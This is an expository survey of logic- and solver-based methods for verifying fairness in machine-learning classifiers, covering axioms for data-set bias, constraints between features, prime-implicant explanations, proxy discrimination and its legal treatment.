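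### The axioms behind the criterion

Ignatiev and colleagues argue that their test for data sets follows from four axioms that any criterion for bias should satisfy:

- *Coding independence.* Renaming values or classes doesn't change the verdict, and neither does merging two protected features into one, or two unprotected ones.
- *Lack of arbitrariness.* A data set in which everyone has the same protected values is unbiased.
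- *Monotonicity.* Removing an unprotected feature can't make a biased data set unbiased.
- *Simplicity.* If a data set is biased, two of its rows are enough to prove it.

They also require the criterion to be *discerning*, which means it must classify at least one data set as biased and at least one as unbiased, and the unbiased one must contain several classes and several combinations of protected values.

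The argument for uniqueness starts by merging all the unprotected features into one and all the protected features into another. Since names don't matter, a criterion can only depend on whether values are equal. By simplicity, it compares two rows, which must have different classes. Their protected values must differ too, or data about people of one race could count as racially biased. The criterion can't require their unprotected values to differ, because removing all the unprotected features would then remove the bias. It can't ignore those values either, because every data set with several classes and several protected values would then count as biased. It must therefore require the unprotected values to be equal, which gives the test above.

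This proof uses slightly more than the stated axioms, because it assumes that once two rows prove bias, adding more rows can't reverse the verdict. Without this assumption, the axioms as worded also allow an unreasonable criterion that applies the same test but passes any data set with three or more combinations of protected values. The assumption matters because it prevents a criterion from weighing one pair against another, so students 7 and 8 can't offset students 1 and 6.

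Ignatiev and colleagues considered another definition, which would have counted the data on those four students as fair. Under it, a data set is fair if, among people with the same unprotected features, the same classes occur for every combination of protected values. This definition violates monotonicity. Suppose students 1 and 6 own boots and students 7 and 8 don't. If the data includes boot ownership, the classes differ by gender within each pair, so the data set fails. Removing that feature merges the pairs into one group in which the same classes occur for both genders, so the data set passes.

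It also seems reasonable to require that adding an irrelevant unprotected feature, such as shoe size in a loan decision, doesn't change the verdict. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that no discerning criterion can satisfy this requirement along with the four axioms. Their example is a bank that records account numbers. Since no two clients share a number, no two rows have the same unprotected features, so any data set passes, even one from a bank that refused every woman.

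Less obvious choices, such as recording exact incomes instead of income brackets, also leave fewer matching rows and so fewer chances to find bias. The solver test for a model doesn't have this weakness if it searches the whole feature space, because the solver can give a man and a woman the same account number.

### What happens when outcomes are random

The test for data sets can also find bias where there is none. Suppose 45 per cent of released prisoners reoffend, and chance alone decides who does, regardless of race. Take two people of different races who are otherwise identical in the data. The probability that exactly one of them reoffends is

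2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495

One such pair is enough for a verdict of "biased". With ten separate pairs, the probability of that verdict is 1 − 0.505¹⁰, or about 0.999. More data makes the error more likely, because there are more pairs. A lower base rate helps only a little. If 10 per cent reoffend, the probability with ten pairs is still 0.86.

A statistical test would instead count how often each race has the worse outcome among the pairs whose outcomes differ. If race makes no difference, the split should be roughly even, as it is for the students.

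Ignatiev and colleagues deliberately take a "purely logical" approach. They point out that a sample may not reflect the population on which the model will be used. For example, a teacher might have picked the examples to cover extreme cases. In that setting, every label is a correct answer that the model should reproduce, so one pair does show that no rule without the protected features can reproduce them all. They acknowledge that simplicity is a restrictive condition and that other notions of fairness become possible without it.

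Their approach to data sets therefore tests whether some function of the unprotected features could fit every label. It can't show whether race influenced the process that produced the labels, since people with the same unprotected features can also have different labels by chance or because of something nobody recorded. This limitation matters more for data on reoffending than for data on promotions awarded by a fixed formula. It doesn't affect the test for a model, because a trained classifier always gives the same answer for the same instance.

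### Learning fair rules with a solver

A solver can also build a fair model from data. Ignatiev and colleagues learn *decision sets*, which are lists of rules such as "sunny and no classes". An instance gets class 1 if it satisfies at least one rule. For a chosen number of rules, the solver decides which features each rule uses and which values it requires, subject to these conditions:

1. Every rule uses at least one feature.
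2. Every row of class 0 breaks every rule.
3. Every row of class 1 satisfies at least one rule.
4. No rule uses a protected feature.

The last condition makes the result fair, because without it the solver could explain the first five students with the single rule "gender 1". With the condition, a single rule must include "sunny" to exclude student 2 and "no classes" to exclude student 3.

If the data set is biased, no solution meets all four conditions. The program then groups the rows that have the same unprotected features, keeps the rows with the most common class in each group and discards the rest. A fair model must give every row in a group the same class, so choosing the majority class gives the highest accuracy any fair model can reach on those data.

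Full accuracy can require very long rules, but allowing the solver a limited number of errors can shorten them. On promotion data for firefighters, accepting 97.5 per cent accuracy reduced the rule set from 68 conditions to seven. The method didn't scale to the Adult income data or the German Credit data.

### Finding where a tree-based model is fair

A verdict on a whole model can be too blunt, since a single violation anywhere fails the model. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) note that an earlier solver-based verifier found only two of 40 models fair. They instead look for readable conditions under which a model's decisions don't depend on protected features.

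For the admission rule, "passed the exam" and "poor grades" are both such conditions, and together they cover everyone except Bob, Scott, Heather and Nancy. Unlike sufficient reasons, these conditions don't have to determine the decision. Among people who passed the exam, for example, the rule admits some and rejects others based on grades alone.

The algorithm first analyses the trees to find a set of boxes, meaning ranges of feature values, that together contain every instance whose decision might depend on a protected feature. It then looks for conditions that keep clear of all the boxes, starting with the shortest. In one example there are two boxes:

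- x₁ is above 1 and at most 5, and x₂ is above 3 and at most 8.
- x₁ is above 4 and at most 7, and x₂ is above 2 and at most 6.

The condition x₁ > 7 avoids both boxes, so the algorithm accepts it. The condition x₁ > 5 avoids only the first box, and x₂ > 6 avoids only the second, but the combined condition "x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 6" avoids both.

Calzavara and colleagues prove that every accepted condition is a valid guarantee, even if the algorithm stops early. If it finishes, its conditions cover everything outside the boxes. The boxes may be larger than necessary, so a case without a guarantee isn't necessarily biased.

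The tests used random forests with sex as the protected feature. The Health data are about predicted ten-year mortality. The table gives the results for the largest forests in the main comparison, which had 13 trees of depth six, after six rounds of the search.

| Data | Test cases with a guarantee | Random instances with a guarantee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 99.4% | 76.5% | about 30 minutes |
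| German Credit | 58.5% | 42.9% | about 5 minutes |
| Health | 98.0% | 74.1% | 13 seconds |

The middle columns show that a check on typical cases can miss many instances that lack a guarantee. In the table, 0.6 per cent of the Adult test cases lacked one, compared with 23.5 per cent of the random instances. Many of the random instances may be unrealistic, but others could resemble people from groups that are rare in the test data.

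The conditions are short enough to read. The most widely applicable one for German Credit covers applicants with no checking account, a known savings status and no instalment plans. Changing the sex of any applicant who meets this condition can't change the prediction.

### Neural networks

The same search with two copies works for neural networks. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes the encoding, in which two copies of the network receive identical unprotected inputs and a solver looks for different outputs. Fairify, an earlier verifier, runs this search with an SMT solver.

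Ordinary tools for checking a network's robustness aren't enough to prove fairness, because they usually examine small changes around one input, and the proof has to cover every possible input. However, it is enough to compare inputs two at a time, because if no two versions of a person that differ only in protected features get different outputs, all the versions get the same output.

When a full proof takes too long, a tool can still look for violations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents PyFair, which joins two copies of a network and explores the paths that calculations can take through them. It runs the network on actual inputs and uses a solver to find inputs that follow new paths. Any discriminatory pair it finds proves bias, but the network may still be biased if the search ends early without finding one.

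Verification doesn't repair a network that fails, so *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) builds a guarantee of individual fairness into training, and the finished network comes with a certificate.

### Proving that groups are selected at similar rates

A model can pass all these tests and still select far fewer people from one group, because other features may differ between groups. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, introduced FairSquare to verify selection rates. It needs the decision program and a *population model*, which is a second program that generates random applicants. The usual requirement is

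Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | not minority) > 1 − ε

where ε sets how large a gap is acceptable.

In one example checked with FairSquare, a program hires anyone whose college ranks in the top five, or whose years of experience minus college rank exceed −5. It never uses ethnicity. In the population model, college rank averages 25, but minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower. Experience averages ten years in both groups. Under these distributions, the program hires about 19 per cent of other applicants and 9 per cent of minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48. FairSquare proves that the program fails at ε = 0.1.

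Multiplying experience by five in the formula makes the program pass. The hiring rates become about 87 and 82 per cent, a ratio of 0.95. Part of the improvement comes from hiring nearly everyone, which leaves less room for the two rates to differ.

FairSquare treats each probability as the volume of a region, weighted by how common its points are. An SMT solver finds boxes inside the region, and their combined weight gives a lower bound on the probability. Boxes found outside the region give an upper bound in the same way. The search ends when the bounds place the ratio on one side of the threshold. The verdict is then certain for that population model but could differ for another.

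Albarghouthi and colleagues tried 39 combinations of decision programs and population models based on the Adult data, with ε = 0.15. Within the time limits, FairSquare proved 21 fair and 11 unfair, and left 7 undecided. All the programs it could settle were fair when the population model treated the features as independent, but several became unfair when the features were correlated, including decision trees that never use sex. The largest neural network it could settle had two inputs and two hidden nodes.

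Equal selection rates can also conflict with fairness through unawareness. One decision tree that was unfair by FairSquare's standard became fair after the researchers added a simple form of affirmative action for women, which lowered accuracy by three percentage points. The modified program fails the test of fairness through unawareness because it treats otherwise identical men and women differently.

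*Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2021) uses *stochastic satisfiability* to measure similar properties. Unlike an ordinary solver, which can choose the value of every variable, a stochastic solver chooses only some. The others take random values with known probabilities, and the solver computes the highest achievable probability that the formula is true. If the formula represents a favorable decision and the solver chooses the protected features, it finds the group with the highest selection rate. Running it on the opposite decision finds the group with the lowest. Justicia can also compare error rates between groups.

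The Justicia paper gives the example of a decision tree for health insurance that uses fitness and income but not age. The tree accepts 72 per cent of people under 40 and 18 per cent of older people. Justicia finds this gap when it uses separate probabilities of fitness and income for each age group. When it uses the same probabilities for everyone, it calculates an acceptance rate of 43 per cent for both groups. The fast version, in which the solver picks the groups, uses the same probabilities for everyone, so it can miss this kind of discrimination. Using separate probabilities takes much longer when there are many groups.

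In a test on this tree, where the true ratio between the groups was 0.26, Justicia reported 0.25. FairSquare and VeriFair, a verifier based on sampling, both reported 0.99. A ratio near 1 would be expected if their population models left out the link between age and the other features. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which introduced VeriFair, acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory because FairSquare never gives a wrong answer. However, that guarantee depends on the accuracy of the population model.

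Justicia was also faster. These are the times in seconds for decision trees, with a limit of 900 seconds.

| Data | Justicia | FairSquare | VeriFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | 0.1 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Titanic | 0.1 | 16.0 | 1.2 |
| Compas | 0.1 | 36.9 | 15.9 |
| Adult | 0.2 | timed out | 295.6 |

Justicia's guarantee allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. With enough data, its estimate of the ratio is unlikely to exceed the true ratio by more than a chosen factor. For linear models, Justicia rounds the weights before encoding them, so the result applies to an approximation of the model.

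Ghosh and colleagues could compare as many as 40 groups at once. On the Adult data, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest was about 0.9 for five racial groups and about 0.3 for 40 groups defined by race, sex and age. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a group's selection rate is an average of its subgroups' rates. Splitting groups can therefore widen the gap between the lowest and highest rates but can't narrow it.

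### Learning where a program discriminates

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Remi, a tool that uses examples to learn when a program discriminates. Remi takes a sample of people, changes each person's protected feature and records whether the decision changes. A decision tree then learns rules that separate the cases where the decision changed from those where it didn't. These rules can act as a guardrail that sends any matching case to a human reviewer.

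Remi also changes features that depend on the protected one. In the hiring program from *Quantifying Program Bias*, changing an applicant's ethnicity changes their college rank by five places. An applicant with 13 years of experience is hired if their college ranks 17th but not if it ranks 22nd. The program never uses ethnicity, so it would pass the solver test, yet Akash and colleagues found 2,250 discriminatory cases among 30,000 applicants.

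The guardrail reduced the number of discriminatory cases to two. It also withheld decisions in 2,670 cases that weren't discriminatory, more than the number it was meant to catch. It worked less well on a program that scores defendants by age and prior arrests, where 1,338 of 3,286 discriminatory cases remained. For one neural network trained on the Adult data, it reduced discriminatory cases by 43 to 88 per cent, depending on which testing tool had supplied them.

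Because Remi learns from a sample, its rules don't prove that the remaining decisions are fair. But an auditor can use them to choose regions that a solver could then check in full.

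## What changes when features are linked to one another?

Features are often linked. Only women can be pregnant, for example, and only employed people can be on sick leave. A *constraint* is a rule that excludes some combinations of feature values. A solver that isn't given the constraints may return a pregnant man as a counterexample, and an auditor may then find bias in a fair model or miss it in an unfair one. Cooper and Bousdira study both errors and propose definitions of fairness that allow for constraints.

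### How ignoring constraints distorts a verdict

In their simplest example, a model awards staff bonuses using three yes-or-no features, of which "male" and "female" are protected:

κ = (male ∧ goals achieved) ∨ (female ∧ goals achieved)

The example assumes that every employee is either male or female, but not both. A solver without this constraint can compare a man who achieved his goals with someone who also achieved them but is neither male nor female. The two differ only in a protected feature and get different decisions, so the model looks biased. Among employees who satisfy the constraint, the rule is "goals achieved", which is fair. The same error can arise whenever an analyst codes a category as several yes-or-no features. It may also affect tests on the Compas data.

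The opposite error occurs in an example about adoption. An agency's rule uses three features: whether the child is of the same race as the first parent (s₁), whether the child is of the same race as the second parent (s₂), and whether the parents are of the same race as each other (s). Only s is protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. Cooper and Bousdira treat matching a child with parents of the same race as legitimate. The rule is

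κ = (s₁ ∧ s₂) ∨ (¬s₁ ∧ ¬s₂ ∧ s)

If any two of the features are true, the third must be true as well, so only five of the eight combinations are possible.

| Child and parent 1 (s₁) | Child and parent 2 (s₂) | The two parents (s) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | approve |
| different | different | same | approve |
| same | different | different | refuse |
| different | same | different | refuse |
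| different | different | different | refuse |

The last two columns match in every row, so the agency approves a couple exactly when the parents are of the same race. But if an auditor examines only the approval in the first row and ignores the constraint, the only sufficient reason is {s₁, s₂}. This set contains no protected feature, so the decision looks universally fair.

If an auditor ignores the constraints, how wrong the verdict on a single decision can be depends on which features the constraints link. The table summarises Cooper and Bousdira's results for this case.

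| Features linked by the constraints | Verdict on existential fairness | Verdict on universal fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected features only | always correct | can be wrong in either direction |
| Protected features only | can make a fair decision look unfair | can make a fair decision look unfair |
| Protected and unprotected features | can be wrong in either direction | can be wrong in either direction |

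Even a constraint on a single unprotected feature can change the reasons for a decision. In one example, a rule accepts anyone with exactly one spouse and any man with none. If the solver allows people to have two spouses, being male doesn't guarantee acceptance, and the only sufficient reason for accepting a man with one spouse is his number of spouses. If a constraint limits everyone to at most one spouse, being male is also a sufficient reason, and an unfair one.

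### Prime-implicant explanations

One remedy is to keep the definition of a sufficient reason but replace the feature space F with F[C], the set of instances that satisfy the constraints. A reason then has to guarantee the decision only for possible instances.

This change isn't enough for the adoption case. The approval in the first row now has two minimal reasons, {s₁, s₂} and {s}. Because {s₁, s₂} is fair, the decision would still be existentially fair, even though the agency in effect selects couples by whether the parents are the same race.

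Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, therefore also compare reasons by their coverage, which is the set of possible instances that match a reason. In the adoption case, {s} covers both approved rows, while {s₁, s₂} covers only the first. A *prime-implicant explanation* is a minimal set that guarantees the decision and whose coverage is not a proper subset of that of any other set that guarantees it. {s} is the only one for this approval.

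Cooper and Bousdira apply existential and universal fairness to prime-implicant explanations. By their definition, the approval is unfair because its only prime-implicant explanation contains a protected feature.

Under the coverage condition, testing protected features first no longer shows whether a decision has a fair explanation. Suppose the deletion algorithm tests s first in the adoption case. It drops s, because s₁ and s₂ together imply it, and then returns {s₁, s₂}. To get a prime-implicant explanation, a program has to search for a guaranteeing set with strictly larger coverage, switch to it, and repeat until there is none. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this takes at most as many searches as there are features.

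### Unfairness with no comparable person

The usual way to prove that a decision is biased is to find a second person who differs only in protected features and gets a different decision. Cooper and Bousdira give an example in which no such person can exist. An employer awards a bonus to men and refuses it to women. The two features are sex and whether the employee has taken three months of parental leave. In this example the law allows only women to take that leave, so no man can match a woman who has taken it.

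An employer refuses a woman who has taken this leave. The usual proof of bias would require a man who had also taken it, but the constraint rules that out. Two minimal sets guarantee that she is refused: {female} and {leave}. {female} covers all women, while {leave} covers only those who took leave, so {female} is the only prime-implicant explanation and the decision is unfair. Without the coverage condition in the definition, the employer could offer {leave} as a fair reason, even though the employer also refuses women who have never taken leave.

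### When the fairness criteria coincide

*Constrained unawareness* is fairness through unawareness applied to F[C], so two instances must get the same decision only if both are possible and they have the same unprotected features. A classifier meets this condition exactly when some assignment of decisions to the impossible instances makes it satisfy ordinary unawareness.

If every decision is universally fair, every decision is also existentially fair. If every decision is existentially fair, the classifier satisfies constrained unawareness. Neither implication holds in reverse when constraints link protected and unprotected features.

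A company's rule about working from home satisfies constrained unawareness but is not existentially fair. Employees may work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, unless they work part-time and took leave both before and after the birth. Sex is the only protected feature, and the rule doesn't mention it. However, women who take either kind of leave must take both, and part-time men can't take both.

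Among part-time employees who took leave, men can work from home and women can't. Constrained unawareness doesn't detect this difference because no part-time man has the same leave record as these women. One explanation for refusing such a woman is {female, part-time}, which covers every part-time woman, including those who took no leave. The fair alternative, {part-time, leave before, leave after}, covers only part-time women who took both kinds of leave. The only prime-implicant explanation is therefore {female, part-time}.

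A stricter adoption rule shows how existential and universal fairness differ. Suppose the agency approves a couple only if both parents are of the child's race. Every decision then has a fair prime-implicant explanation, but every refusal of a mixed-race couple also has the unfair explanation {s}, because two parents of different races can't both match the child. Cooper and Bousdira suggest that existential fairness may be too weak a standard here, since a rule that approves the couple if at least one parent is of the child's race is universally fair. Such an alternative doesn't always exist. If the only features are one protected and one unprotected feature that are always equal, every universally fair classifier gives everyone the same decision.

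All three criteria coincide when no constraint links a protected feature to an unprotected one. To see why, suppose a classifier satisfies constrained unawareness and T is a prime-implicant explanation of its decision on x. Let y be any possible instance that agrees with x on the unprotected part of T. Replacing y's protected values with x's gives another possible instance, because no constraint connects the two groups of features. This new instance matches all of T, so it gets x's class, and by unawareness y gets the same class. The protected part of T is therefore unnecessary, and since T is minimal, it has no protected part. When constraints do link the two groups, the replacement may produce an impossible instance, and the proof fails.

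Constrained unawareness also implies existential fairness under a weaker condition. Constraints are *loose* at an instance x unless one of x's protected values is shared by every possible instance with x's unprotected values and by some other possible instances too. In practice, when constraints are not loose at x, it is usually because the unprotected features reveal a protected one. In the company's case, a full-time employee who took no leave could be a man or a woman, so the constraints are loose there. A part-time employee who took both kinds of leave must be a woman, so the constraints are not loose there, and an auditor has to check that decision separately. Looseness doesn't depend on the classifier, so an auditor can check the constraints once for all models that use the same features.

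### The cost of each check

Constraints make most of the fairness checks harder. The table gives Cooper and Bousdira's results, where Σ₃ᵖ, Π₃ᵖ and Π₄ᵖ are higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

| Check | One decision | Whole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained unawareness | in coNP | coNP-complete |
| Existential fairness | in Σ₃ᵖ | in Π₄ᵖ |
| Universal fairness | in Π₃ᵖ | in Π₃ᵖ |

The extra levels come from the coverage condition. To show that a fair explanation exists, a program must find a set, confirm that it holds for every possible matching instance, and rule out every unfair set with larger coverage. The entries for existential and universal fairness are upper bounds, and Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether the problems for single decisions are that hard.

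An auditor can test constrained unawareness with a single call to a SAT solver, by adding the constraints to both copies of the model in the usual search for a discriminatory pair. Checking existential or universal fairness generally requires a solver for formulas with alternating quantifiers. If the constraints are loose, the same SAT call also decides existential fairness for the whole classifier. If no constraint links protected and unprotected features, it decides universal fairness too. Checking whether the constraints are loose is in Π₂ᵖ.

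Cooper and Bousdira report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the complexity of their definitions makes them difficult to apply.

### Effects on the length and number of explanations

Constraints can also shorten explanations. In *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2021) treat a classifier as undefined on instances that violate the constraints. They explain an acceptance by computing ordinary sufficient reasons for the formula "if the constraints hold, the classifier accepts", which existing software can do. They prove that every sufficient reason found without the constraints has a counterpart under them that is at least as general, and that the shortest reason under the constraints is never longer than the shortest without them.

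One of their examples is a company that shortlists graduates based on the courses they took. Without constraints, the reason for shortlisting one student is that she took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Since probability is a prerequisite for artificial intelligence, the reason under constraints omits probability.

Linking features can still increase the number of reasons for a decision. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree on 6,945 patients with head injuries and explained one of its predictions. Without constraints, the prediction had one reason with four conditions, two of which ruled out age groups. Adding the constraint that each patient belongs to exactly one age group produced a second reason, which replaced those two conditions with the patient's own age group. This reason is shorter but covers fewer patients, so requiring the largest coverage would discard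 it. Gorji and Rubin keep both reasons to avoid losing the shortest explanation.

In other cases, the coverage condition removes many redundant reasons. Suppose, in an example adapted from Cooper and Amgoud, that a classifier uses only one feature, and a constraint makes that feature true exactly when at least ten of 20 other features are true. For an instance in which all 21 features are true, any ten of the 20 guarantee the decision, which gives 184,756 reasons in addition to the feature that the classifier uses. The coverage condition leaves only the feature that the classifier uses.

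Yu and colleagues measured the effect of constraints on real data, using rules they had extracted from the data sets. They did not apply the coverage condition. The table gives the average size of the smallest sufficient reason before and after they added the rules.

| Data | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| Compas | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
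| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Recidivism | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

Contrastive explanations, however, grew. With constraints, a program may not be able to change someone's marital status to "married" without also changing "not in a family" to "husband" or "wife". The average size of the smallest contrastive explanations rose from 1.0–1.4 features to about 1.2–2.2. In a few cases, the smallest one grew from one feature to 14 or 15.

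An explanation that relies on extracted rules is only as sound as those rules. Yu and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that removes the rules one at a time to find which ones the explanation needs. It lists those rules so that a person can reject any that seem doubtful.

Cooper and Amgoud also define versions of their explanations that hold only within a sample. A program can compute these in polynomial time, but explanations of different decisions may then conflict. For example, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk, and another that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which feeds its young on milk and also lays eggs.

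### Proxies as logical inferences

A model that never receives a person's sex can still treat men and women differently if other features reveal it. Sonna and Grastien define a *proxy* in terms of what one can infer from a set of known constraints, K. An unprotected feature q is a proxy for a protected feature p if there is some *context*, meaning a condition that mentions neither feature, in which:

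- K and the context don't by themselves determine p's value
- adding a particular value of q does determine it
- at least one possible person fits the context and has that value of q.

In one version of the German Credit data, no woman is both single and borrowing for a car. With this adopted as a constraint, a single applicant who wants a car loan must be a man. Loan purpose therefore acts as a proxy for sex among single applicants, as does marital status among people borrowing for a car.

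Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a proxy exists, there are two models that agree on every possible person, although only one of them is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition. The proof takes an unbiased model and a person whose sex the proxy reveals. Changing only that person's sex gives a combination of features that no possible person has. Reversing the model's decision on that combination makes the model biased without changing its decision on any possible person.

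They therefore extend the definition of bias. An explanation is a *factor of proxy discrimination* if it doesn't contain the protected feature but all the possible people it covers have the same value for that feature. A model is biased under K if, for at least one person, every explanation either contains the protected feature or is a factor of proxy discrimination.

This definition catches cases that Cooper and Bousdira's tests miss. Suppose an employer refuses a bonus to anyone who took the three-month parental leave and pays it to everyone else. The only prime-implicant explanation of a refusal is {leave}, which contains no protected feature, and the rule passes all three tests. But only women can take this leave, so {leave} is a factor of proxy discrimination.

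### Yahya's credit rating

Sonna and Grastien apply their framework to a credit applicant called Yahya, a single man borrowing for a car. The model rates him a good risk. The explanation for this rating consists of his values for age, savings, duration of last credit, loan purpose and marital status. Under the constraint, only men can have this combination of values, so they conclude that his rating is biased and depends mainly on his gender.

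Their definition refers to all of a person's explanations, but they give only one for Yahya. He may have another that omits loan purpose or marital status, and it could apply to women too. Two solver queries could settle this. The first would fix all of Yahya's values except sex and loan purpose, and the second all except sex and marital status. If either set of fixed values guarantees the good rating, he has an explanation that applies to both sexes. If neither does, all his explanations are biased in the extended sense.

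The constraint itself is also doubtful, because it rules out Hawa, a single woman borrowing for a car, whose rating Sonna and Grastien explain. Nothing prevents a single woman from borrowing for a car, so the constraint describes a gap in the data. Hawa has all five of the values in Yahya's explanation, and the model rates her a good risk too. Yahya's explanation doesn't include his sex and holds over the whole feature space, so the model would give the same rating to a woman with his record.

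Sonna and Grastien next ask whether women have an equivalent way to get a good rating. They assume that creditworthiness rests on *aptitudes*, which don't depend on sex but may show up in different recorded features for men and women. A mapping pairs each explanation for one group with a counterpart for the other. A decision is fair if at least one explanation of it has a counterpart that guarantees the same decision.

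For this mapping, Sonna and Grastien put age, job, housing, savings, credit amount and duration in a base set, whose values must stay the same. Loan purpose and marital status may change. Account balance doesn't appear in any of the sets. Yahya's counterpart explanation describes a woman who is not single and has the same values for age, savings and duration. It doesn't include loan purpose. The model rates such a woman a good risk, so they judge the decision about him fair.

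This verdict depends on a hand-built mapping. Nothing in the data or the model shows that a woman who isn't single is the right counterpart for a single man borrowing for a car. Another analyst might have chosen a single woman borrowing for something else, and the model might have rated her differently. An auditor who chose the mapping after seeing the model's decisions could pick one that gives the desired verdict. To prevent this, someone who understands lending would need to justify the mapping before the audit.

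The counterpart also contains the applicant's sex. If removing sex would break the guarantee, then the model itself is biased, by the theorem for classifiers without constraints. Sonna and Grastien accept that an explanation may sometimes have to include the protected feature or its proxies to treat groups equivalently.

### Causal and legal accounts of proxies

Proxies can also be treated as protected features. Cooper and Bousdira warn against doing this for every feature that shares a constraint with a protected one. A person must be employed to be on maternity leave, but that isn't a reason to protect employment. They suggest using a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and protecting every feature reachable by following the arrows from a protected feature. There is an arrow from sex to maternity leave but, in their example, none from sex to employment.

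Their criterion, *fairness through causal independence*, allows a decision to depend only on features that remain unprotected after this extension. It would forbid denying bonuses to people who took leave that only women can take, but it can be too strict. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) cites graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men partly because they applied to more selective departments. Gender influenced the choice of department, but the overall process was judged legal. Cooper and Bousdira leave such exceptions to experts in each field.

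*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) defines a proxy as a direct or indirect effect of the protected feature that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A model discriminates through the proxy if setting the proxy to a different value would change the model's predictions, either directly or through other features that the proxy affects. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject but a lot to years of programming experience. Studying computer science leads to more programming experience, so changing the subject would change the prediction. A sufficient reason could still leave out the degree subject, because it can hold experience fixed while the subject changes, as if the two were independent.

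A proxy's legal importance depends on the jurisdiction. In European Union law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and an employer can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group, and it is lawful if the rule has a proportionate justification. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was direct sex discrimination because pregnancy is inextricably linked to sex. US law is narrower because disparate treatment, the American counterpart of direct discrimination, requires intent or an explicit classification. Most scholars have therefore assumed that leaving protected features out of a model is enough to avoid disparate treatment.

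Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for this kind of direct discrimination. *Proxy capacity* means that the model contains a criterion inextricably linked to the protected characteristic, and *proxy use* means that the model applies this criterion in a way that leads to less favourable treatment. Logical explanations can provide evidence for both. In the bonus example, the constraint that only women can take the leave shows capacity, and the presence of leave in a minimal reason for refusal shows use. The evidence for both is much weaker in Yahya's case, because the features are linked only by a gap in the data and his rating was favourable. Weerts and colleagues also warn that a model that passes both tests may still directly discriminate.

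There is no agreed definition of a proxy. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compares definitions based on statistical association, causation and intention, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. He treats a feature's capacity to act as a proxy as a matter of degree. He warns that because there are many ways to measure this capacity, an auditor could label many features as proxies even if their overall association with the protected feature is weak.

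Some definitions of proxy discrimination also depend on why a feature is predictive. Weerts and colleagues describe one by the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which requires the protected characteristic to be a cause of the outcome. An insurer that predicts medical costs from membership of a support group would meet this definition, because the gene for Huntington's disease leads to both membership and higher costs. If education affects both vocabulary and religious belief, a hiring model that predicts qualifications from vocabulary could disadvantage religious applicants, but it would not meet the definition. A logical constraint can't separate these cases, because it specifies which combinations of feature values occur, not what causes them.

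### Links that are only statistical

Many proxies reveal a protected feature only with some probability. In redlining, for example, banks denied loans to people in certain neighbourhoods because of the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. As long as people of every race live in every neighbourhood, no logical constraint links neighbourhood to race.

Grabowicz and colleagues show how a model can learn this kind of discrimination by itself. In their example, loan clerks set an interest rate using a base rate β₀, the applicant's salary x₁ and race z, with white applicants having higher values of z:

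rate = β₀ − x₁ − z

The clerks ignore the applicant's postcode, x₂, which has higher values for wealthier areas. Its correlation with race is r, and salary is unrelated to race. If an analyst trains a linear model on these decisions but leaves race out, the model learns

rate = β₀ − x₁ − r·x₂

Postcode partly stands in for race, and its weight grows as the correlation between them gets stronger. With r = 0.6, each extra point of neighbourhood wealth lowers the rate by 0.6, although the clerks gave wealth no weight.

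Suppose a bank uses this model to approve applicants whose predicted rate is below some limit, and suppose no constraint involves race. The resulting classifier passes every logical test in this section. It doesn't use race, so it satisfies constrained unawareness, and all its decisions are universally fair. It also has no proxies under Sonna and Grastien's definition, because they prove that a proxy can exist only if some constraint involves the protected feature.

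When the constraints come from data, this verdict can depend on a single record. If 999 of 1,000 people in a postcode are of one race, no rule links the postcode to that race. But if the remaining person's record is missing from the data, a program can extract the rule, and the postcode becomes a proxy for race.

Accidental gaps in a data set can also create false constraints. Suppose five feature values are independent and a fifth of the population has each one. In a data set of 1,000 people, there is a 73 per cent chance that nobody has all five. A program that extracts rules from these data could treat that combination as impossible.

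Auditors therefore need to measure statistical links separately, for example by counting how many people in each group match a given reason. If 95 per cent of the people who match a reason for refusal are of one race, the auditor has grounds to investigate further, even though the reason doesn't contain race and isn't confined to one group. This count requires data on race. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for keeping sensitive variables, because removing them leaves proxies such as postcode and employment history in place and makes differences between groups harder to assess.

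Grabowicz and colleagues instead change how the model is trained. Their methods remove the protected feature's influence and keep the influence of every other feature close to what it was when the model included the protected feature. In the loan example, the postcode would then have no weight, as in the clerks' original decisions. Cooper and Bousdira regard logical constraints as a special case of statistical correlation and leave the general case to future work.

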